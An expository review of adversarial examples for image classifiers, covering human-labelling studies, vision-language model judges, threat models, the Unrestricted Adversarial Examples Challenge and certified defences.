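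Combining votes makes most sense if every image has one right answer that people occasionally miss. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested images of digits that might not have one right answer. They steered a diffusion model towards images that one classifier rated about equally likely to be either of two digits, or that two classifiers labelled differently, for example as 3 and 7.

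The researchers showed these images to 400 people and asked them to choose a digit from 0 to 9 for each. They excluded 154 people for failing check questions. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers on 19,943 images, or about six per image. On more than half of the images, the answers were clearly split. In most cases, people chose one or both of the two digits the researchers had aimed for.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the answers. Training on everyone's answers raised accuracy on these images by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one participant's answers added about 5 points for that participant, and this individual training improved accuracy for 241 of the 246 participants. Random slips cannot be predicted from a person's other answers, so part of the disagreement reflects stable differences in how individuals read digits. The researchers also used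 two participants' personal models to make images that pushed those two people towards different answers.

For images like these, there is no single noise-free function o. If one person consistently reads a 3 where another reads a 5, a classifier that returns "3" is right by one oracle and wrong by the other. Wei and colleagues made their images to divide people, so the problem should be much smaller for ordinary digits. The larger gain from the group's answers also suggests that people share most of what they see. But an attack on a classifier can also produce images near the boundary between two classes, and such images may explain some of the disagreement among Song and colleagues' workers.

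### "What is this?" and "Has this been altered?"

A person can read a digit correctly and still notice that the image looks wrong. Song and colleagues tested this separately by having annotators pick the synthetic image out of a pair. They ran the comparison with PGD for both certified MNIST classifiers, using a different PGD limit for each.

| Classifier | PGD limit | PGD images identified | Generated images identified |
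|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 0.31 | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 0.2 | 87.6% | 78.2% |

If annotators recognised some images for certain and guessed on the rest with even odds, 92.9% means they recognised about 86% of the PGD images, and 76.8% means they recognised about 54% of the generated ones. The generated images were less conspicuous, though PGD did better against the second classifier, probably because it needed a smaller change.

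These percentages don't measure whether the images match their intended labels, since a neat 1 can pass the test even if the attacker requested a 7. Weissl and colleagues asked their judges both questions and took frequent "Unsure" answers about the label as a sign that the images may lie outside the valid domain.

### The SCOOTER study

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to answer the question about alteration more rigorously than earlier studies of unrestricted attacks. They tested six published attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, on an ImageNet classifier adversarially trained at 4/255. All six started from the same 2,966 photographs, which the classifier labelled correctly. Each photograph showed a single ImageNet object and had no visible editing.

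Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They had to pass the colour-vision test without a mistake and then spot the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The main task also included three badly distorted photographs and three images with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two of these six checks was excluded. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited remained after these steps and dropouts for other reasons.

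Across the six experiments, 346 people completed the study. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, using a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether attacks are imperceptible with an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that two averages differ by more than a set margin. An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in both directions. An ordinary significance test that found no difference would not show that an attack is imperceptible, because a small study may miss a difference that exists.

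They set the margin at 0.2 points. To choose it, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the three colour experiments and calculated each group's average rating of the real photographs. In the experiment with the widest spread, these averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92. A difference of up to 0.2 could therefore arise from the choice of participants alone.

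| Attack | Method | Photographs that yielded an adversarial image | Rating, altered images | Rating, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours chosen regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions from a library of realistic colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
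| DiffAttack | Alters a diffusion model's latent code | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Samples from a diffusion model tied to the original's content | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Searches a diffusion model's latent space | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed. The smallest gap, AdvPP's 1.11, is more than five times the margin. Newer methods did not always look better, since SemanticAdv, the simplest attack, had a smaller gap than three of the others. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have needed more visible changes to fool the robust classifier than they would to fool a weaker one.

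Participants were also more likely to doubt real photographs when the altered images shown with them were harder to spot. Ratings of the real photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but 0.72 alongside ACA's images and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. Participants in those two experiments also took longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 to 19.

The study does not show whether any label changed, because participants never had to name what an image showed. An image of a lizard with red patches has obviously been edited, but it still shows a lizard. Dunn and colleagues' definition accepts any recognisable input, so this image counts as an adversarial example however low its rating. Label preservation is a more serious worry for ACA, because its images only vaguely resembled the originals and often showed the main object in an abstract form. The average rating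 of −1.16 does not measure how many people would still have recognised that object.

The participants were also alert to edits, because they had just seen typical examples and half of the photographs they rated came from an attack. Someone scrolling past a single image would probably notice less, so the study is a strict test of imperceptibility but does not estimate how often an attack would arouse suspicion in everyday use.

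Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for these ratings. A relative of FID ranked Natural Color Fool best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of what people thought. In Weissl and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, FID closely tracked human ratings of realism. The number of images may explain part of the reversal. Distances of this kind tend to be too high when they are computed from few images, and AdvPP produced only about 240 adversarial images, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. Measures that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but even the best of them rarely correlated above 0.3 with the human ratings.

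### Images that mislead people too

Some attacks change people's answers as well as the classifier's. Such an attack may have fooled the people, or it may have changed the correct answer.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten networks would confuse two classes, such as cats and dogs. They gave each network an input filter that imitated the blurring of the human eye, and changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps. Then 38 people saw each image for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and chose between the two classes.

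People made more mistakes on these images than on unaltered photographs or on control images, to which the researchers had added the same pattern upside down. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the loss of accuracy at about 10%. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. They picked the attack's target class more than half the time, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

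Calling these answers mistakes requires some other standard. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if human answers defined the correct label, nobody could make an adversarial example for humans. They used the label that people had given the unaltered photograph as the correct one. They argued that the change was too small to alter the true class, since people with unlimited time generally still gave that label. In the field's notation, the person with 65 milliseconds is the classifier f, and the person with unlimited time is the oracle o.

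In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. People choosing between "cat" and "dog" were wrong 13.5% of the time on images with changes of 32 steps, compared with 8.9% on control images. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern may have hidden some useful detail.

They then tried changes of only 2 to 16 steps and asked a different question. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example, even if the photograph showed an omelette. With changes of two steps, people chose the version expected from the attack 52% of the time, which was reliably above 50% but far below the 85.3% for a neural network not used to make the images. When asked simply to classify a single image, people made few errors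 even at 16 steps, so a change can sway a comparison without altering the label people would give.

The answer options also matter. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate how a machine will label many kinds of adversarial image, including static, but this does not mean they see the object the machine names. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied between participants and images. Agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the available answers. Some participants seemed to make educated guesses from features such as colour. A short list of labels with no way to decline can therefore make people appear to recognise something they do not.

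This caution also applies to the study by Gaziv and colleagues, which gave people a list of animals with no "none of these" option. But people chose the category the researchers had aimed for more often than guessing would explain, and longer viewing hardly changed the result. In such a case, we can't defend the original label by saying that a person with more time would choose it.

Bartoldson and colleagues say their altered CIFAR-10 images fool humans, and conclude from this that making networks more like people will not solve the problem of adversarial examples. But under the definition of A_u, if careful human judgement is the oracle, a network that always agreed with it would have no adversarial examples. Their conclusion requires a ground truth that people can get wrong, such as the fact that the camera photographed a frog.

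The object in a photograph determines the photograph's true class, but an image made from scratch has no such object behind it. Elsayed and colleagues observe that it is philosophically difficult to say what the real class of such an image is. The only alternative to human judgment is the class the attacker requested, and using that would make the generator the oracle. A hurried or careless person can therefore mislabel a generated image, but it makes little sense to say that people in general are wrong about it.

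### Vision-language models as judges

Human judgement is expensive. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of one SCOOTER study at about £215, compared with at most $4.90 for GPT-4o to rate all the images from one attack. They gave GPT-4o, which processes both images and text, instructions based on those for the human participants.

GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs as real. It rated 89% to 95% of the images from four of the attacks as modified, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It gave AdvPP's images an average rating of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, whereas people gave them −0.52. People also found AdvPP's images the hardest to identify, so GPT-4o was least accurate on the images for which a judge would have been most useful. Fazlija and colleagues recommend using GPT-4o only as a first screen.

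GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have been tested on other visual tasks. *DifFRACT* (2026) comes closest to the problem of a missing label. It had a vision-language model and human annotators answer the same questions about images from diffusion models. In four of five experiments with three annotators each, the model agreed with an individual annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. It was weaker at counting and at judging whether a reflection had disappeared, where it agreed with a single annotator on 72% and 63% of questions, respectively.

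*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used model judges to detect answers that describe an image the answering model was never shown. The judges agreed well with people on blank images. They agreed less on unrelated images, where the human annotators also disagreed most. Overall, the better judge caught 96% of the cases that people had identified, but people agreed with only about 60% of its flags.

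A judge's overall agreement with people can also hide unstable answers. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested thirteen vision-language judges on items with an attached image that the judges were supposed to ignore. The judges agreed with the human majority about 54% of the time whether the image was fitting, misleading or absent. But swapping the fitting image for the misleading one changed 17.1% of the labels. These changes cancelled out in the overall agreement rate.

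Much higher figures usually come from an easier task. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 99.0% of 300 items. That judge only had to decide whether another model's answer matched the correct one, which it was given but which isn't available for a newly generated image.

Another option is to have people label some of the images and a program the rest. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) studies this approach for software testing. People compare a subset of altered images with their originals, and the program learns from their decisions and several measures of image similarity to predict how they would judge the rest. Researchers can have people check more images for higher accuracy, or fewer to save effort. The method needs an original for comparison, so it does not directly apply to images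 made from scratch.

### A judge with the classifier's weaknesses

Suppose people would read an image as a 7 but the classifier labels it "1". If a model judge makes the same mistake, the researcher will conclude that the generator drew the wrong digit and will count the classifier's error as a failed attack. This makes the classifier look safer than it is.

A model that is accurate on ordinary images can still be a poor judge of adversarial ones. In Song and colleagues' transfer experiment, the ordinary ResNet misclassified only about 0.7% of normal digits. Used as a judge, it would have rejected 7.3% of the adversarial digits whose labels people had confirmed, and 26.2% of those with added noise.

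The ResNet was not used in the search. A classifier that is used in the search is a less reliable oracle, because the attack can search for images that it assigns to the intended class whether or not a person would. This applies to the auxiliary classifier in Song and colleagues' attacks on SVHN and CelebA.

A judge can instead share the generator's weaknesses. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Collins and colleagues used for NatADiff, encodes prompts with part of CLIP. If CLIP also scored the finished images, it might accept some that match its representation of a burger but that a person would not call a burger, making the attack look stronger than it is.

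Large vision-language models can also be fooled. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes attacks that make such a model mistake one picture for another by changing pixels by at most 4/255. Checking one model against another cannot reveal mistakes that both make. *VisInject* (2026), for example, reports a judge's agreement with a "human" labeller that was actually another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7.

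A modest number of human labels can correct for a judge's errors, provided they come from images on which the attack succeeded. Suppose the judge confirms the intended label for 80% of these images. People then label a random sample, which shows that the judge confirms 95% of the images that really have the intended label and 30% of those that do not. If p is the true share with the intended label, then

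0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.80

which gives p ≈ 0.77. Had the judge confirmed 60% of the wrong images instead, p would be only 0.57, although its own figure would still be 80%. The two error rates must also be measured afresh for each attack. GPT-4o's results in SCOOTER show how much they can vary, since the same model with the same instructions detected 95% of the altered images from one attack and 29% from another.

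## If every mistake counts, what can be required of a classifier?

Given a trustworthy label, we can decide whether an image belongs to A_u by comparing the label with the classifier's output. The set that Song and colleagues defined therefore contains exactly the mistakes a classifier makes on images people can label. One objection is that these are ordinary errors, so the word "adversarial" seems to add nothing. Another is that if robustness means having an empty A_u, no useful classifier is robust.

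The second half of the objection still holds for the best current models. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested several of them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting points and completing jigsaws. The most accurate, GPT-6 Astra, got 92.6% right on the standard puzzles and 80.6% on puzzles from outside the standard distribution, with nobody attacking it.

Gilmer and colleagues largely accept the first half. They write that mistakes found by an attacker's search "are still just errors", though worth removing. For "adversarial" to mean more than "wrong", it has to refer to something the definition of A_u leaves out, such as why someone submitted the image or what they were able to submit.

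### The attacker's intention

*Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (OpenAI, 2017), by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four colleagues, defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The definition doesn't limit the size of the change or require the attack to succeed.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) explains why an input should not have to fool the classifier to count as an adversarial example. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 images designed to fool a classifier, and it gets 150 of them wrong. If all 1,000 count as adversarial examples, its error rate on them is 15%, and a better classifier might bring that down to 5%. Under the definition of A_u, only the 150 misclassified images count, so the error rate on adversarial examples is 100% for every classifier. We can still compare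 two classifiers by the size of their A_u or by how easily someone can find a member of it, but not by their accuracy on it.

Goodfellow gives the example of a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which an image-tagging model described only as "material". The photograph counts as adversarial because he looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. His family could tell that it showed fruit and guessed that it was an apple, but they weren't sure, so a panel of judges that had to be unanimous might have rejected it.

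The drawback is that intention isn't visible in an image. If a shopper took the same photograph by chance, the same pixels would not be an adversarial example. That distinction is reasonable in computer security, where the aim is to stop an attacker. Intention matters less for a self-driving car, which has to recognise a stop sign whether or not anyone meant to disguise it. The definition doesn't remove the oracle problem either, because someone still has to establish that 150 of the 1,000 answers were wrong.

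### Photographs that nobody altered

Ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong are a good test of these definitions. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a dataset of 7,500 such photographs. It covers 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that confusing them would be a glaring mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.

The team downloaded photographs that users had tagged on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. The team discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times, and selected by hand the clear photographs that showed a single class. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the two networks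 left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the team chose 80 of those.

DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard photographs of the same classes. The failures often came from the background or from a loose resemblance. For example, networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and labelled photographs of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A.

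The 2% does not measure performance on everyday photographs, because the filter had removed about 89% of the dragonfly photographs before anyone chose the final set. The photographs were also selected using ResNet-50s and are hard for those networks in particular, so a later network with different weaknesses may do much better.

The labels came from the users' tags and from graduate students, who memorised the classes so they could exclude photographs showing more than one. The team estimates that people get about 90% of the dataset right. People's answers therefore sometimes differ from the official label, even for photographs of real objects. If a majority vote were the oracle, some of these photographs might drop out of A_u.

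The rest belong to A_u but, like most ordinary test errors, almost certainly not to A_p. Whether they are adversarial by intention depends on whose intention counts. The dragonfly photographers were not trying to fool anyone, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs because networks failed on them. The intention definition makes most sense if it applies to whoever submits an image, regardless of how the image was produced.

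Other researchers have defined natural adversarial examples without reference to intention. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) uses the condition for A_u, restricted to realistic images that occur naturally. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) also requires that an imperceptible change to the misclassified image would make the classifier right, which excludes the errors deepest inside a region where the classifier fails. On the line from 0 to 10, with the true boundary at 5 and the classifier's at 4, the errors lie between 4 and 5. If changes of less than 0.5 are imperceptible, the errors from 4 up to 4.5 qualify, but those from 4.5 up to 5 do not, because they are too far from any A that the classifier recognises.

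### One mistake, sent again and again

Test accuracy is an average over images collected in the same way as the training data. Goodfellow points out that an attacker can push accuracy below this average in two ways, by choosing unusual inputs and by repeating one that works. Suppose a classifier is wrong about one photograph in 10,000. Someone who uploads holiday pictures will hardly ever see a mistake, but an attacker who has found one misclassified photograph can cause a mistake every time by submitting it again. The size of A_u therefore matters less to the attacker than whether they can find one member of it. Gilmer and colleagues report that, on one artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the classifier got fewer than one random input in 100 million wrong.

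The simplest way to find a mistake is to submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. It works on any defence whose test error is above zero. Many defences against small perturbations increase test error, which makes this attack easier. They conclude that more mistakes among the inputs an attacker may use can only make a classifier easier to attack.

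Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with that conclusion in a separate passage. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image per starting image, so its outputs occupy no volume in the space of images. Yet most undefended networks misclassify most of these images, and anyone can compute them. Between two classifiers with equally many errors, Goodfellow would prefer the one whose errors are harder to find, come with lower confidence, are less useful to an attacker, or are less likely to fool other models. Classifiers can meet such requirements to different degrees, so the requirements can separate good classifiers from bad ones even though every A_u has members.

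It is also possible to calculate when a defence is worth its cost. If it loses c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains r points on attacked ones, it makes fewer mistakes overall once the share of attacked images exceeds

c / (c + r)

A defence that loses 5 points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains 45 points on attacked ones would be justified if more than 10% of the images came from attackers. For an ImageNet defence called adversarial logit pairing, the threshold was 7.1%. This threshold applies only to the attack used to measure r, and a stronger attack would raise the threshold.

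### What the attacker can submit

Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to improve security should say what the attacker is allowed to do and name a real situation where those rules apply. They describe five sets of rules. The last column of the table lists what a person or a test must check before the attack counts as a success.

| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Real situation | What has to be judged |
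|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found | Whether people can tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Whether it is still the same match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A banned person in disguise, passing a face-recognition camera and guards | Whether the guards would notice |
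| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that evades a detector | Whether the advertisement is readable or the program does its harm |
| No constraint | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Nothing |

The boxing match and spam examples require an oracle to determine labels, but not to judge whether an input looks suspicious. Viewers of a pirated stream don't mind if the picture is cropped or someone has filmed it from a television. The content-preserving rule is stricter than label preservation, since a different boxing match would have the same label but would be no use to people who wanted to see this one. For malware, the oracle can be a test run, as it was for the malicious PDF files.

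The disguise is the opposite case. The person at the gate is banned whatever the camera records, so the right answer is already known, and the only open question is whether a guard becomes suspicious. The stolen phone case requires neither kind of oracle, because the correct answer depends on who is holding the phone, not on what the picture shows. The thief is not the owner, so every unlocking is a mistake, even with a picture that looks like television static. Such a picture can't belong to A_u, because people would give it no label.

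A_u is closest to the content-constrained rule, since it admits any image that shows a recognisable member of a class. If O contains only realistic images, as in Song and colleagues' paper, the attacker must also avoid suspicion. The dispute over whether a 7 on a fuzzy background should count is therefore partly about which attacker the researcher has in mind.

To see how much the rules matter, Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its l∞ limit of 0.3. Their attack could change background pixels by any amount but left alone every pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. A perturbation ball large enough to include these images would also include other digits, so a larger ε would not have been a sensible defence. A second attack drew a line across the digit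 at a random angle and usually needed about six tries.

Both attacks give each altered image the label of the original digit, so they don't need a generator or a panel of judges to label it. The background attack leaves the strokes intact, so the digit should stay readable. The random line is more likely to change the digit, because a line through a 1 could make it look like a 4 or a 7.

### Bird or bicycle?

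The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018 was an attempt to set a standard for unrestricted inputs that a classifier could actually meet. They wanted to cover more than the perturbation ball, and they estimated how little it contains. They treat an image as 229 by 229 pixels with 256 possible values each, of which a limit of 16 brightness steps allows at most 32. The balls around ImageNet's 40,152 test images then cover at most

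40,152 × (32/256)^52,441

of all images, or about 1 in 10^47,354 (the paper prints 1 in 10^4,494). Almost all the images outside the balls are meaningless static, however, so this does not show what share of recognisable images the balls leave out.

Defenders would publish the code and weights of a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers could submit any image. An image would break the defence if every judge agreed that it was unambiguously a bird and the model answered "bicycle", or the reverse. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money, and the other half was for attackers.

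Several of the rules make the missing label easier to supply. The task has only two classes, which people hardly ever confuse. At least three judges would look at each image, and it would count only if all of them chose "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. On the form, judges were instructed to choose these answers only if they were confident that no other judge would disagree. The object also had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and to fill at least half of the image.

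These conditions replace O with a much smaller set, O*, on which the oracle should be close to noise-free, but many real mistakes no longer count. For example, a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car is not in O*, although a self-driving car needs to recognise it.

Permission to abstain deals with the images near the edge. A model that finds an image confusing can decline to answer, so it doesn't have to place the boundary between the classes exactly where people would. The contest requires only that a model make no confident mistakes, or in the notation of A_u, that the set

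C = {x ∈ O* : f(x) ≠ "abstain" and f(x) ≠ o(x)}

be empty. A model that always abstained would meet this requirement without being any use. Brown and colleagues therefore required 80% accuracy on a private set of clean photographs. A model could abstain on at most a fifth of them and had to be right about the others.

On the line from 0 to 10, the classifier with its boundary at 4 is wrong from 4 up to 5 and in the pocket between 7.0 and 7.4. If it abstained in both places, it would make no confident mistakes and still classify all four test images, 2, 3.8, 5.2 and 9, correctly. If it answered only near 2 and 9, it would also make no mistakes, but it would be disqualified for covering only half of the test images. So a classifier can pass this test without agreeing with the oracle everywhere. It could also pass while abstaining on every unusual bird, because the 80% rule applies only to clean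 photographs.

The rule that a single image breaks a defence also makes labelling easier, because the contest needs only one label that everybody accepts. A study that reports a success rate needs labels for hundreds or thousands of images, and its result shifts if some of them are wrong. If the defenders in the contest dispute a label, a review board can ask more judges. An attacker whose image is rejected as ambiguous can submit a clearer one.

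The 90-day period is used in place of a proof. Judges can only assess images that someone has found, so an unbroken defence might still make confident mistakes that no team discovered. Surviving 90 days would be stronger evidence if more skilled attackers had tried.

### What became of the contest

Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* announced the contest in September 2018 and invited entries for a warm-up. The warm-up used fixed attacks of known kinds: 1,000 images with small l∞ changes, 1,000 shifted or rotated images, and 100 images with small l2 changes. The leaderboard on the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, gives each model's accuracy after abstaining on the 20% of images it is least sure about.

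| Entry | Date | Shifts and rotations | l∞ changes | l2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence about unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues built a defence that added random noise to each image and rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1. It completely stopped both of the small-change attacks, because those attacks rely on gradual changes in the output or a stable decision boundary, but it did not correct the model's mistakes. They expected the warm-up to attract such defences, so they wanted a second stage with attackers who could adapt.

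There is no sign that the second stage ever opened. In April 2020 the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a status note preserved by Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a record updated in December 2025. So the contest has not shown whether any model could go 90 days without a confident mistake, which is what it was meant to test.

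### What a proof can cover

A proof would be better than 90 days without a successful attack, but it needs a precise statement of what to prove. Proving that A_u is empty would require writing down o and O for a human being, and anyone who could do that could use o as the classifier.

The proofs that exist replace A_u with something a computer can check. They have the form

f(x) = ℓ(x) for every x in S

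where S is a set of images with an exact description and ℓ(x) is the label that the researcher has assigned to x. For the certified defences of 2018, S was the perturbation ball around a test image, and ℓ was the test image's label. Goodfellow notes that each certificate applied to one particular kind of ball. The protection of adversarial training was just as narrow, since attackers could break the network of Mądry and colleagues by measuring the change with another norm. For the same reason, a peer reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues objected that attacking certified defences with generated images was not a fair evaluation, because those defences had promised nothing about such images.

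Other choices of S would bring a proof closer to what an unrestricted attacker can do, but each adds an assumption about the labels.

| Set S | Assigned label | The guarantee misleads if |
|---|---|---|
| All images within ε of a test image, under a norm | The test image's | A small change alters the true label |
| All changes to a test image that a generative model has learned to make, up to a set strength | The test image's | The model has learned changes that alter the true label |
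| All outputs g(z, y) of a generator, for codes z in a set region | The requested class y | The generator draws another class |
| All images within a set perceptual distance of a test image | The test image's | The distance ignores a difference that people see |

As an example of the second row, suppose a generative model learns from pairs of photographs of the same scene, one taken in morning light and one in the evening. It can then change the lighting in a new photograph, using a latent code z to control the change. Limiting the size of z gives a set of realistic changes that no pixel norm could describe. A proof over this set would cover changes in lighting as the model represents them, but not a sticker or a new camera angle if the training pairs contained neither.

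A guarantee over a generator's outputs doesn't depend on a test image, so it comes closest to the attack that Song and colleagues used. But it also covers the outputs the generator gets wrong. Suppose a generator asked for a 7 draws something else for 2% of the codes. A classifier proven to answer "7" for every code is certain to be wrong about that 2%, or at least about the images that show another digit, while a perfect classifier would answer "7" for only 98% of the codes and so could not meet the guarantee. The certified MNIST network that agreed with people on 12% of the handmade digits failed in the same way, although its guarantee covered a ball around each test image instead of a generator's outputs.

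One could instead draw codes at random and estimate how often the classifier gives the requested answer. This doesn't require a proof about a whole region, but it measures the classifier's average performance on the generator's usual output, while an attacker searches for unusual codes.

A perceptual distance raises a different difficulty, because a neural network computes it. A classifier can be trained against attacks that stay within such a distance, but its measured accuracy then applies only to those attacks and to that network's version of the distance. A distance that always matched people's judgments of class would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues also find it somewhat circular to use neural networks to measure the robustness of neural networks.

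For the near future, they suggest a test that involves no proof. Researchers would list families of changes that leave the content alone, such as altered backgrounds or rotations, and keep some of them out of training. If a classifier also resists the families left out, its robustness is less likely to depend on the particular attacks its designers had in mind. Goodfellow had hoped that defences against small perturbations would generalise in this way, but found by 2018 that the best ones worked by optimising the benchmark directly and did not extend beyond the ball of small perturbations.

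### Defences in 2026

Much recent work on defences still concerns perturbations inside the ball, now often for CLIP and similar models, which larger systems use to read images. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) reports a training method that keeps 64.05% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks limited to 2/255, compared with 0.00% for standard CLIP. Accuracy on unaltered images was 81.42%, higher than standard CLIP's 74.90%.

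Some defences lose more accuracy on unaltered images than this. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares defences by their average accuracy over a range of datasets. On unaltered images, earlier defences scored between 49% and 56%, while the paper's own method, R-Adapt, scored 64% to 67%. R-Adapt's strongest version averaged 57.2% under attack. These attacks make only small changes to existing images, so none of the figures measures resistance to images made from scratch or to strange photographs like those in ImageNet-A.

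*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It tests vision-language models on natural adversarial images in three tasks: naming what an image shows, marking out the objects in it, and answering questions about it. It concludes that the image-processing components of these models need forms of robustness that adapt and generalise better than the current ones.
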